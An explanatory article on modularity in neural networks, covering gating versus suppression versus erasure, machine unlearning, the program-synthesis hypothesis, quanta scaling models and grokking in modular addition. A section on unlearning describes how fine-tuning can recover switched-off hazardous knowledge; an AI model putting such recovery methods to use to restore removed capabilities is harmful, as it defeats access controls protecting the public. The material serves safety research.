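# Do neural networks learn reusable algorithmic modules, and can a module be switched off without being erased?

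## Modules, gates, suppression and erasure defined

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. People do not set these values by hand. A training procedure adjusts them, example by example, until the function does something useful, such as predicting the next word of a text. The people who build a network therefore do not automatically know how it produces its outputs. It might have parts with separate jobs, such as adding numbers or matching brackets, and reuse each part wherever its job comes up, as a program calls a subroutine. Some researchers think that training searches for solutions of roughly this kind. Alternatively, every job might use nearly all the values at once.

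A *module* is a part of a trained network that performs one identifiable function and whose removal leaves other functions largely intact. The two questions here are whether training forms modules and what remains when one is disabled. The second matters in practice because the same knowledge can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes serving different users from one model, with such knowledge switched off for users who don't need it. Whether this protects anyone depends on how much of the knowledge a determined user could recover.

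### How a network computes and learns

Most of the adjustable values are *weights*. A unit of the network, or neuron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the *bias*, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The numbers these operations produce on a particular input are the network's *activations*. They change from one input to the next even though the weights stay the same.

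Training needs a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. *Gradient descent* calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. Suppose a network has a single weight $w$, the input is 3 and the right answer is 6. The squared error is $(3w-6)^2$. At $w=1$ the loss is 9 and its slope is −18, so with a step size (the *learning rate*) of 0.01 the weight rises to 1.18, and the next step starts from there. Training often includes *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, whatever the examples are. A weight will therefore drift towards zero unless the examples counteract the shrinking.

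Developers train large language models in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) on a broad range of text. *Fine-tuning* continues training on narrower data to fit the model to a task or change its behavior. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* that a fall in performance after fine-tuning does not show that the model has lost the underlying information. Much of the difficulty in what follows comes from this difference between losing performance and losing information.

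Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token position, called the *residual stream*. Two kinds of component read from it and add to it. *Attention heads* move information between positions. Each head computes a set of weights over the positions, summing to one, and copies information from the positions in those proportions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a text that mentions the sharpness of a debate and later the sharp lines of a bridge. Heads can connect "sharpness" with argument and "sharp" with physical shape. *MLP layers* (multi-layer perceptron layers) work within a single position. They multiply the stream by one matrix of weights, add biases, apply a nonlinearity such as ReLU, and multiply by a second matrix.

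Because every component adds its output to the stream, the state of the stream after layer $\ell$ is a plain sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field that studies the internal workings of networks, write it, with some scaling operations left out, as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the encoded input. A researcher can therefore take one term out of the sum and see what the network does without it. The catch is that later components read the stream too, so that removing an early term also alters what the later ones compute.

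### Features, circuits and modules

A *feature* is a pattern in the activations that stands for some concept, such as a language or a colour. Barez and colleagues say that a feature's strength should predict whether the concept is present, and that turning the feature up or down should change the behaviour to which the concept is relevant. Individual neurons often respond to several concepts with nothing obvious in common, so researchers now more often look for features as directions in the space of activations rather than as single neurons.

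The leading explanation for these mixed neurons is *superposition*, the storage of more features than there are dimensions. For example, a plane can hold three features as arrows 120 degrees apart, but a signal of strength 1 along one arrow then reads as −0.5 along each of the other two. A ReLU can cut off those negative readings, and the interference does little harm if the features seldom occur together. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) explains that this is why superposition helps only when features are rare. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues cite work in which mixed neurons arose even though there were enough neurons to give every feature its own.

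A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that researchers train to pull such features apart. It turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds $h$ from that list. Training minimises the error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty on the size of $z$, $\|h-D(z)\|^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$, where $D$ is the decoder that does the rebuilding and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Each entry of $z$ is only a candidate feature, because the features it learns can vary with the random seed of the training run.

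A *circuit* is a set of connected components (neurons, attention heads, features) that together carry out a computation. The best-known example continues repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, a small transformer uses two attention heads to predict C. The first head stores the previous token's identity at each position, so the position of C includes the information that B came before it. At the second B, the other head attends to the position that follows the earlier B and copies the token there, which is C.

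To show that a circuit does what they claim, researchers test whether the behaviour suffers without it (necessity) and whether the circuit alone can produce the behaviour (sufficiency). Small circuits rarely pass both tests. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit usually explains 60 to 80 per cent of a behaviour's variation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, also stresses that the test results hold only for the behaviour and the range of examples that the researchers chose.

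A circuit is a module only if removing it leaves the network's other abilities largely intact. The two heads in the example may not meet this condition, because superposition can make them share directions or weights with other functions, and removing them would then damage those functions.

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) define a module by its function, as a subset of weights responsible for a chosen task. They look for it with a *mask*, a list of zeros and ones that marks which weights stay active. The weights kept by the mask form a *subnetwork*. Inverting the mask drops those weights and keeps the others, which shows what the network can do without them.

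Their definition separates two properties that people easily confuse. *Specialisation* means different functions use different weights. *Reuse* means the same function, needed in several places or tasks, uses the same weights. A network that computes both $a \times b$ and $(c+d)\times e$ needs multiplication twice. If it learned two separate multipliers, it would be specialised, and one could remove either multiplier, but it would have no reusable subroutine.

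### One module, disabled in different ways

Take a network made of a core and one module. The core always outputs 1. The module multiplies its input $x$ by a weight $w=2$, adds a bias $b=0$ and applies a ReLU, and a gate $g$ multiplies the result:

$$y = 1 + g\cdot\text{ReLU}(wx+b)$$

With the gate at 1 and an input of 3, the module contributes 6 and the network outputs 7.

*Gating* switches a module's contribution on or off with a variable, a mask or a condition on the input, and leaves the module's weights unchanged. Setting $g=0$ gives 1, and setting $g=1$ gives exactly 7 again. Roland and colleagues build the same arrangement into a language model. Each MLP layer has a core that is always on and several smaller modules beside it, and the layer's output is the sum of the core's output and the outputs of the modules whose indicators are set to 1.

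*Suppression* is a change that stops a behaviour but leaves the computation or information behind it recoverable with little effort. If the gate stays open and the bias is set to −10, the module still computes $2\times3$, but the ReLU turns the negative sum 6 − 10 into 0, and the network outputs 1. Resetting the bias to 0 restores the output of 7. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) similarly shows that, in networks trained not to report a feature, restoring a single bias can recover part of the lost detection.

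*Erasure* removes a function so thoroughly that regaining it takes about as much training as learning it for the first time. If the weight is set to 0, for example, the module computes $\text{ReLU}(b)$, which does not depend on the input whatever the bias is. A bias of 6 produces the old answer for an input of 3, but it produces that same answer for every other input.

| State of the module | Output for input 3 | Output for input 6 |
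|---|---|---|
| Intact | 7 | 13 |
| Gated, $g=0$ | 1 | 1 |
| Suppressed, $b=-10$ | 1 | 3 |
| Erased, $w=0$ | 1 | 1 |
| Erased, then $b=6$ | 7 | 7 |

The gated, suppressed and erased networks all output 1 for the input 3, so testing only that input can't distinguish them. The input 6 identifies the suppressed network, because 12 is large enough to overcome the bias. The last row shows that a correct answer on one input can look like recovery even when the function has not returned.

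Researchers can help distinguish suppression from erasure with a *probe*, a small predictor they train on a network's activations to test what information those activations carry. In the suppressed module, the sum just before the ReLU is $2x-10$, so a probe there could recover the input exactly, while a probe just after the ReLU would receive only zeros for any input up to 5. In the erased module, neither place carries information about the input. However, a powerful probe may construct the answer from loosely related signals, and a successful probe shows that information is present without showing that the network uses it.

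*Ablation* means setting a component's contribution to zero, or to a neutral value, to see what the network loses. Zero ablation of the module is arithmetically the same as closing the gate, but ablation is an experiment, while a gate is a control meant for use. Zero is also an arbitrary choice, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes. If the inputs are positive and average 3, the module contributes 6 on average, and any later layer has adapted to totals around 7. Cutting the total to 1 could disrupt that layer just because the total is unusual, even if the missing information didn't matter. Mean ablation replaces the contribution with its average, here 6, so the total stays typical but no longer varies with the input. Resample ablation, one of the variants described in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), replaces the component's activation with its activation on another,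 randomly drawn input.

### Erasure against a budget

The weight of 0 counts as erasure against someone who may change only the bias. Someone who may also change the weight can work out that $w$ must be 2 from one example of the right behaviour (3 in, 7 out). But learning the function in the first place would have taken the same single example. Erasing a function doesn't make it hard to learn, but it removes any advantage over learning it from scratch.

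In real models, whether a capability counts as suppressed or erased depends on how much data and computation may be used to recover it. *Machine unlearning* tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data, the *forget set*, while preserving its performance on other data, the *retain set*. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts a capability as concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can bring it back without changing the weights, and as erased otherwise. By that test, negative preference optimisation, an unlearning method that penalises agreement with the forget set, erases capabilities, although the paper acknowledges that light fine-tuning can bring some of the knowledge back.

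Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, allow brief fine-tuning on as much data as the forget set contains, and call forgetting reversible if performance on the forget set then returns nearly to its original level. Under that rule they class runs of the same method as reversible, though the method had done only mild damage in those runs. The two papers can both be right, since they allow different amounts of data. Roland and colleagues allow 512 sequences, about half a million tokens, for their larger models. They expect that with much more data or computing power an attacker would partly recover a capability even from a model that had never trained on the relevant texts.

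This is why the usual measure is *relearning time*, the training needed to regain a lost function compared with the training needed to learn it from scratch. It gives a quantity instead of a yes-or-no answer. In the example, with the gate open, the bias fixed at 0 and the input always 3, each step at a learning rate of 0.01 closes 18 per cent of the distance between $w$ and 2. A fresh weight of 0.01 needs 24 steps to come within 0.02 of the target. A weight that has decayed only to 1.9 needs 9 steps, and one that has decayed to 1 needs 20, so keeping half of the weight saves only a sixth of the training. Suppression can gradually become erasure in this way. Luo and colleagues found that after fine-tuning has silenced a behaviour, weight decay causes internal representations to be lost sooner.

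How quickly a model relearns forgotten material depends on the data used to retrain it. Xu and colleagues saw the fastest recovery when they fine-tuned on the forget set itself, and slower recovery with retained or unrelated data. But in one comparison in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), training on text about the same topic recovered nothing even after many steps, while text with a similar sentence structure restored the forgotten keywords within a few updates. Slow relearning on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that relearning would be slow on another.

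A network already trained on English will learn virology faster than one with random weights, whether or not it had ever learned any virology. Relearning speed should therefore be compared with that of a model that has had all of the same training except the forget set, not with that of a network trained from scratch. For large models this control is usually too expensive to train, but smaller experiments can include it. *UNO* (2025), which studies models that generate images, compares how quickly an unlearned model and a retrained control begin to produce the forgotten class again. In a single run on a standard set of handwritten digits, the unlearned models produced less of the forgotten class than the control did after 50 updates on 20 examples.

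A model that once learned a function can be slower to relearn it than a model that never knew it, as the example with the bias shows. With the bias at −10 and an input of 3, the ReLU outputs 0, and it still outputs 0 after any small change to the weight or the bias. The slope of the loss is therefore zero, and gradient descent on that input would never reopen the module. The weight of 2 is still there, though, so a person who reset the bias by hand would restore the function immediately.

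## The hypothesis that training searches for programs

Some researchers, many of them at AI companies or in interpretability (the study of networks' internal workings), think deep learning succeeds because gradient descent finds short programs that explain the training data. If they are right, trained networks should contain reusable parts, because reusing parts keeps a program short. Supporters concede that nobody has yet stated the idea precisely.

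### An ideal that nobody can run

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal method for predicting any sequence of data. *Solomonoff induction* starts with every program that could make such predictions and gives each one a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the program's length in bits. It then raises the weights of the programs that predict well, and its own prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions. If a 20-bit program and a 30-bit program predict equally well, the shorter one keeps $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times the weight of the longer one.

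Solomonoff induction is a good way to learn because, over a long sequence, it predicts nearly as well as any short program. Suppose a program of length $\ell$ gives the whole sequence a probability $P$. The average includes that program with weight $2^{-\ell}$, so it gives the sequence a probability of at least $2^{-\ell}P$. If the loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability, the total loss of Solomonoff induction is at most $\ell$ bits more than the program's, however long the sequence grows. For a 1,000-bit program, that is at most 1,000 extra bits over a million predictions.

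Nobody can carry out the method exactly, because no general procedure can determine which programs will finish running. Even approximations take exponential time. The hypothesis is that gradient descent finds similar programs with a reasonable amount of computation, without listing them.

A *program*, in this sense, is a composition of simple pieces that each take only a few inputs. A logic gate takes two or three bits, for example, and a Turing machine reads one cell of its tape at a time. The limit matters because a piece that could take every input at once would be a lookup table. A table for the parity of 20 bits (whether the number of ones is odd) needs $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, entries, while 19 two-input gates compute the same thing. Every network is already a program in the trivial sense that a computer can run it, so the hypothesis concerns what training adds. On this hypothesis, training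 configures a network much as an engineer configures a blank programmable chip into a particular circuit.

The most direct evidence comes from networks whose internal computations researchers have analyzed. For example, a small transformer learns a trigonometric method for modular addition. *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) traced a car detector in the image classifier InceptionV1 back to detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies. The network used its detectors for simple shapes, such as edges, to recognize many categories. But results this clear are rare, and in language models the same kind of analysis usually explains only a small part of the network. The case for the hypothesis therefore depends heavily on indirect evidence.

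### The indirect evidence

Some of this evidence concerns network size. A classical theorem shows that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function, given enough neurons, but the number needed can be enormous. To approximate every function of $d$ inputs to within an error $\varepsilon$, a continuous approximation method needs at least roughly $\varepsilon^{-d/r}$ parameters, where $r$ measures how smooth the functions are. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $r=1$, that is 1,000 parameters for 3 inputs and $10^{20}$ for 20. This growth is called the *curse of dimensionality*. A photograph can supply a million inputs, yet networks of practical size classify photographs well, so the functions they learn must have some special structure.

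Supporters think this special structure is compositional. If a small circuit of logic gates computes a function, a reasonably small network can compute it too. Theorists have also constructed functions that deep networks can represent compactly but shallow ones can represent only with exponentially many neurons, and these tend to be functions computed step by step. However, these results show what a network can represent, and training might never find those representations. The special structure could also be geometric. If natural photographs lie near a low-dimensional surface within the space of all possible images, the relevant $d$ is small, and programs aren't needed to explain how networks escape the curse of dimensionality.

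A second kind of evidence comes from networks with far more capacity than they need. Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, trained the same image classifier on real labels and on random ones. It fitted both sets, but it performed well on new images only when trained on the real labels. The network's capacity was the same both times, so it can't explain the difference. On the program view, training finds a short program when one exists and otherwise falls back on something like a lookup table. The experiment shows that training favors some solutions over others, but it only modestly supports a bias toward short programs, because a bias toward smooth functions might produce the same result.

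Supporters also point out that different networks come to resemble one another. Researchers can often map the activations of one image model onto those of another with a simple linear transformation, even when their architectures differ. We would expect this if there were only a few good programs to find, but it would also happen if gradient descent tended to reach the same few solutions because of how it searches. Moreover, a linear map between activations shows that two networks carry similar information, which they may have computed in different ways.

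### Discrete programs in a continuous space

Programs are discrete, but a network's weights vary continuously. Replacing an addition with a subtraction can change a program's behaviour completely, while a tiny change to the weights changes a network's output only slightly. Identifying a program with the function it computes doesn't remove this difficulty, because different programs can compute the same function. A network that has memorised the whole table of modular sums gives the same answers as one that uses the trigonometric method, but runs a different program. The program a network runs must therefore depend on its weights.

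The *representation problem* is that the space of weights has no natural division into regions, one for each program. For example, suppose $w$ increases from 0 to 2 in the module $\text{ReLU}(wx)$ from the earlier example. At 0 there is no doubling subroutine and at 2 there is one, but no point in between is a natural place to say that it appeared. If we say it appears as soon as $w$ exceeds 0, we have to count it as present at $w=0.000001$, where it contributes almost nothing.

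A possible solution relies on weights that can change without affecting the output. In the suppressed module from the earlier example, small changes to the weight or the bias have no effect as long as the inputs lie between 0 and 4. Mathematicians call such a point in weight space *degenerate*, meaning that the weights can move in some direction without changing the output for any input, at least to first order. At that point, the network acts like a smaller one without the module, so its effective size can vary across weight space even though the space is continuous.

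*Singular learning theory* studies how degenerate points affect learning. Suppose a network has two weights and its loss is $w_1^2+w_2^2$. The weights with a loss below 0.0001 form a disc with an area of about 0.0003. If the loss is $w_1^2$ alone, and $w_2$ can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, they form a strip with an area of 0.02, about 64 times as large. A Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all weights that fit the data, would therefore favour the second, degenerate case, where only one weight affects the loss. Supporters hope to use the theory to define programs by their patterns of degeneracy and to explain why training favours the simpler ones. But its classical results concern Bayesian learners, whereas gradient descent follows a single path.

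The *search problem* is to explain how gradient descent reaches a short program. The loss measures errors on the data and usually has no term for program length. Gradient descent also uses only local information, yet it would have to succeed where explicit searches take exponential time. A short program can be hard to reach by small improvements. For example, a tiny program can compute the parity of 3 particular bits out of 100, but there are 161,700 possible sets of three. If a network has found two of the right bits, their parity agrees with the answer only half the time, no better than guessing.

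Supporters speculate that programs with shared parts lie close together in the space of weights, and that simple programs lie on the way to complex ones. Gradient descent could then build a program piece by piece. There is no proof yet that real networks have this geometry.

### Is this more than function fitting?

The usual name for the hypothesis, "deep learning as program synthesis", has caused some confusion. Specialists in programming languages have long used *program synthesis* for practical techniques that build programs from specifications or examples, and the usual term for learning programs from data is *program induction*. Supporters of the name reply that "induction" suggests predicting sequences, a description that doesn't extend well to reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. They add that gradient descent seems to construct a program instead of enumerating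 candidates, but this is a weak reason to prefer "synthesis", since enumeration is one of the first synthesis techniques students learn.

Critics also doubt that the hypothesis adds anything to the familiar view that learning is function fitting. Every program computes a function, so searching for a program is already a kind of function fitting. Supporters agree, but they also claim that a neural network finds a program when it fits a function. Polynomial regression does not do this in any interesting sense, because a person fixes the form of the answer by choosing polynomials. A neural network can represent almost any efficient computation, and supporters claim that training selects short, compositional ones. This could be false even though networks fit functions, so the hypothesis does add something to the function-fitting view.

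The same reply leads to the opposite complaint, that the hypothesis is too obvious to need defending. On this view, a network would naturally find fairly simple solutions with shared parts, though not the simplest ones. One critic expects networks to be about as modular as living things or artificially evolved programs, which have many separate parts but also many odd connections between them. If so, removing a module could damage much else even if the program hypothesis is broadly right.

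### Does illegibility count against it?

Researchers have failed to read a complete program out of most networks. Supporters of the hypothesis respond by citing *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017), which applied the methods of neuroscience to a chip that ran Atari games. The methods included measuring individual transistors and disabling them to see which games were affected. These techniques did not reveal how the chip worked, although it was certainly running programs. A single transistor might help to calculate the score, draw a figure and play a sound, so its role makes little sense at the level of the game. Neurons with several unrelated roles may likewise belong to a program that researchers are examining at the wrong level.

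The comparison shows that a network can run a program even if we can't read it, but failing to read it is still weak evidence against the hypothesis. If, for illustration, today's tools failed on 80 per cent of networks that run programs and 99 per cent of networks that don't, a failure would multiply the odds in favour of the hypothesis by about 0.81 (0.80/0.99). Further failures with the same tool add less, because they may all have the same cause. The chip also differs from a trained network in that everyone already knew it ran programs, because people wrote them.

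A game's subroutines are separate in its code, but they all run on the same transistors in the chip. A network might similarly run a modular program on shared weights, in which case deleting the weights one module uses would damage others too.

Failing to find a readable program in a trained network would be stronger evidence against the hypothesis if researchers had first shown that their methods can find programs known to be there. They could test a method by planting known programs in networks and checking that it recovers them. If the method then failed repeatedly on networks that had learned from data in the ordinary way, a flaw in the method would be a less likely explanation.

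The hypothesis would also be weaker if training regularly missed short programs that the network could represent. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) report such a case in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*. They trained transformers on 300 numbers to turn numerals into English number names. A short program can do the task, but after ordinary training a ten-layer transformer correctly named only 84.9 per cent of a balanced test set and 61.7 per cent of numbers with zeros in the middle, such as 3002. When the researchers added training targets derived from a program for the task, the same architecture reached 94.7 per cent on the balanced test set and 89.0 per cent on numbers with zeros in the middle.

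The network could therefore represent a better solution than ordinary training found. The 300 examples contained little evidence about internal zeros, so the result doesn't refute the hypothesis. But a strong preference for short programs should help most when data is scarce.

### Skills in discrete units

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) offer a similar but more quantitative hypothesis. They try to explain why a network's average loss falls smoothly as its size or training data grows, a pattern described by *scaling laws*, even though particular abilities can appear suddenly. They propose that networks learn indivisible units, or *quanta*, such as a fact or a small algorithm. On this view, a network either has a given quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most useful ones first.

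Their third assumption is that some quanta are much more useful than others, in a regular way. Training examples call for the $k$-th quantum with probability

$$p_k=\frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant and $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the sum of $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ over all $k$, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose each example needs exactly one quantum, and the loss on that example is $b$ before the network learns the quantum and $a$ afterwards. A network that has learned the first $n$ quanta then has an average loss of

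$$L_n=a\sum_{k\le n}p_k+b\sum_{k>n}p_k=a+(b-a)\sum_{k>n}p_k$$

The last sum is the share of examples whose quantum is still missing. For large $n$, an integral approximates it well, and $\int_n^\infty k^{-(\alpha+1)}\,dk=n^{-\alpha}/\alpha$. Therefore

$$L_n-a\approx\frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, the removable loss falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$. About 7.6 per cent of it remains after 100 quanta and 3.8 per cent after 400. Each halving requires four times as many quanta, so the next requires 1,600 in total.

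If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, then four times the parameters also halve the loss. For data, suppose a network can learn a quantum only after seeing a fixed number of examples of it. Rarer quanta then need a larger dataset, and the number of quanta learned from $D$ examples grows as $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$. The removable loss falls as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$, which is $D^{-1/3}$ for $\alpha=0.5$, so halving it takes eight times the data.

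Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on 500 artificial tasks, each of which was to compute the parity of 3 bits out of 100. They made some tasks more common than others, with $\alpha=0.4$. The loss on each task stayed level and then dropped. The drops came at different times for different tasks, and the average loss fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism works when the data has the right structure, but the researchers had built that structure into the data.

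The evidence is less clear in the Pythia family of language models. Across the six smaller sizes that Michaud and colleagues measured, the loss fell with an exponent of 0.083, which means that halving the removable loss takes more than 4,000 times as many parameters. The largest model didn't fit the curve. If each prediction depended on one quantum, the loss on any token should drop at one model size, but for most tokens it improved at several. Michaud and colleagues suggest that these tokens depend on several quanta, though they admit that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. Enough small steps can imitate any smooth curve, so it is hard to tell the two explanations apart from this evidence.

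They also looked for quanta directly in the smallest Pythia model. For 10,000 tokens that it predicted well, they calculated how changes in the weights would affect the loss, and grouped tokens with similar effects. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing a numerical sequence. If the theory is right, a graph of group size against rank, on logarithmic scales, should have a slope of about −1.08. They measured −1.24, which agrees within the uncertainty, but the uncertainty is large, at least 0.2. A slope of −1.24 would mean $\alpha=0.24$, and halving the loss would then take about 18 times as many parameters, instead of 4,000 times as many.

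### How the model has fared

Later work has kept the idea of ordered skills but changed the assumptions about how networks learn them. In the original model, quanta are learned independently, and one that is half as common takes twice as long to learn. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds in its test that this model accurately predicts the effect of parameters but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with training steps. It proposes a "domino" model in which, with certain common training methods, the time to learn the $n$-th skill grows only in proportion to $n$. For $\alpha=0.5$, halving the loss would then take four times as many steps, compared with eight times as many in the original model.

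*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) addresses another simplification, the assumption that parameters and data limit learning separately. It uses the quanta model to motivate a formula in which both jointly limit the number of skills learned, although other formulas are also consistent with the model.

The assumption that a network either has a skill or lacks it looks doubtful as a description of its internals. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), networks gradually built up internal features that had little visible effect, then suddenly mastered the whole task. A jump in performance may therefore be the last step of a gradual process. Smooth scaling laws don't require discrete skills either. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives these laws from statistical regularities of language, such as the rate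 at which new words appear as a text gets longer. A power law in the loss is therefore poor evidence for quanta in particular.

Minniti and colleagues drop the assumption that quanta are independent. In their version, a network tends to learn next the available quantum with the highest ratio of demand (how often examples need it) to difficulty, given what the network has already learned. Computing $x^8$ is hard from scratch but easy for a network that can already square numbers, because it only has to square three times. In artificial parity tasks, their predictions for how loss falls with network size were within 6 per cent of the measured exponents. Their predictions for how it falls with the amount of data were off by 10 to 27 per cent, even over a middle stretch of training they had selected. They have not yet tested the theory on natural language.

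Their experiments also bear on whether networks reuse what they learn. Some of the parity tasks were "children" whose answers could be built from the answer to a "parent" task. When children appeared only 1.1 times as often as parents in the training data, networks learned the parents first, an order that allows reuse. When children appeared 5 times as often, networks learned most of the children first, which suggests they had found direct shortcuts. The functions were the same in both cases, so whether a network had a part to reuse depended on how often each kind of task appeared in the training data.

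## How a network comes to compute modular addition

Addition modulo 5 works like a clock with five hours, numbered 0 to 4. Four hours after 3 o'clock, the hand has passed 0 and points to 2, so 3 + 4 = 2 modulo 5. Researchers have worked out almost completely how small networks do modular addition. They have also tracked the method as it formed during training and replaced an earlier solution, so modular addition is a good test of what happens to a computation that a network stops using.

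### Memorising first, generalising later

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables of operations such as addition and division modulo 97. Each number was an arbitrary symbol to the network, so nothing in the input showed that 4 comes after 3. In one run, a network trained on half of the division table learned those entries almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. It did little better than guess on the other entries until about 100,000 steps, and it needed nearly a million steps to get almost all of them right. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

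The delay grows quickly as the data shrinks. Power and colleagues trained networks on a table of permutations and reduced the share of the table used for training from 30 to 25 per cent. Each percentage point they removed lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent, so removing all five made it five to eight times as long. For the operation $x^3+xy^2+y$ modulo 97, the networks memorised the training data but didn't generalise, even with 95 per cent of the table. That formula is short, so training doesn't always find a short program that fits the data, at least not within the 100,000 steps they allowed.

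### Adding by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer adds numbers modulo 113. The network places the numbers evenly around a circle and adds them by adding their angles. Adding a full turn to an angle leads back to the same point on the circle, just as adding 113 to a number leaves it unchanged modulo 113.

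In general, for addition modulo $p$, the number $a$ gets the angle $wa$, where $w=2\pi k/p$. The whole number $k$ is the *frequency*, the number of times the angle goes around the circle as $a$ runs through all $p$ numbers. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b))=\sin(wa)\cos(wb)+\cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

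It then gives every possible answer $c$ a score, or *logit*, and a higher score means a more probable answer:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c))=\cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc)+\sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

For each $c$, $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ are constants that the output weights can hold, so this last step is only a weighted sum.

Take $p=5$, $a=3$, $b=4$ and $k=1$. Each number is worth 72 degrees, so 3 is at 216 degrees and 4 is at 288. Their cosines are −0.81 and 0.31, and their sines are −0.59 and −0.95. The first identity gives (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81, and the second gives 0.59. These are the cosine and sine of 144 degrees, the position of the number 2. The scores are:

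| Answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

The products in the identities are the hard part for a network to compute, because a neuron adds its weighted inputs rather than multiplying them. An attention head can multiply because it scales the information it copies by an amount that depends on the input. Two of the network's four heads computed products this way. The other two made the sines and cosines larger, and the MLP layer completed the identities.

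With 113 numbers on the circle, one frequency is no longer enough. Neighbouring positions are 3.2 degrees apart, so the wrong answer nearest to the right one scores 0.998. Changing the frequency only changes which wrong answer is nearest. At frequency 14 it is the answer 8 places away, because 14 × 8 = 112, one short of 113. But at frequency 35 the same answer lies almost opposite the right one and scores −0.990. If the network adds the two sets of scores, the right answer gets 2 and this wrong one gets about 0.01. The answer 16 places away still scores 0.994 and 0.961 at these two frequencies, so the network needs a third frequency at which that answer scores low.

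The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6. Probabilities depend exponentially on scores, so making the right answer 100 times as probable as the best wrong one requires a gap of 4.6 between their scores. To reach that gap, the network would have to multiply its scores by about 3,000 with one frequency, but only by about 2 with these five. Using several frequencies therefore lets it keep its weights much smaller.

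### Testing the explanation

Of the 512 neurons in the MLP layer, 433 closely followed a formula built from the sines and cosines of a single frequency. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those neurons' activations with the formula's values, the loss rose by only 3 per cent. Just ten directions in the layer's activations mattered to the output, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies. Keeping only these directions halved the loss. Removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by treating all 113 answers as equally likely.

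The circuit is therefore necessary and sufficient for the task. Four more training runs, each from different random starting weights, learned the same algorithm but used different sets of three or four frequencies.

It is harder to say whether this circuit is a module. The network does only one task, so removing the circuit can't show whether other functions would survive. Most of the network's neurons do divide into groups by frequency, with 44 in the group for frequency 14. The network thus has five near-copies of one method, one for each frequency, rather than a single subroutine that it reuses. But a one-layer network uses each neuron only once per answer, so it could hardly have reused one copy for all five frequencies.

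### Three phases of training

The network trained on 30 per cent of the possible pairs, about 3,830, for 40,000 *epochs*, or passes through those pairs. Nanda and colleagues wanted to know what was happening during the thousands of epochs when it seemed to be stuck. They treated the network's scores as a sum of waves of different frequencies, which let them delete some waves and keep others.

The *restricted loss* is the loss when only the five key frequencies are kept, so it measures how well the trigonometric circuit works by itself. The *excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when only those frequencies are removed. A memorised table is spread over all the frequencies, so removing five has little effect on it. A low excluded loss therefore means that the network still relies on memory.

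| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During circuit formation, the network relies less and less on memory, even for the pairs it has memorised. Its answers to new pairs are still wrong, because the memorised part adds misleading scores. When the researchers deleted everything outside the key frequencies, accuracy on all pairs improved earlier in training than it did in the intact network. So for thousands of epochs, the network had much of the ability to do modular addition, but ordinary tests would not have detected it.

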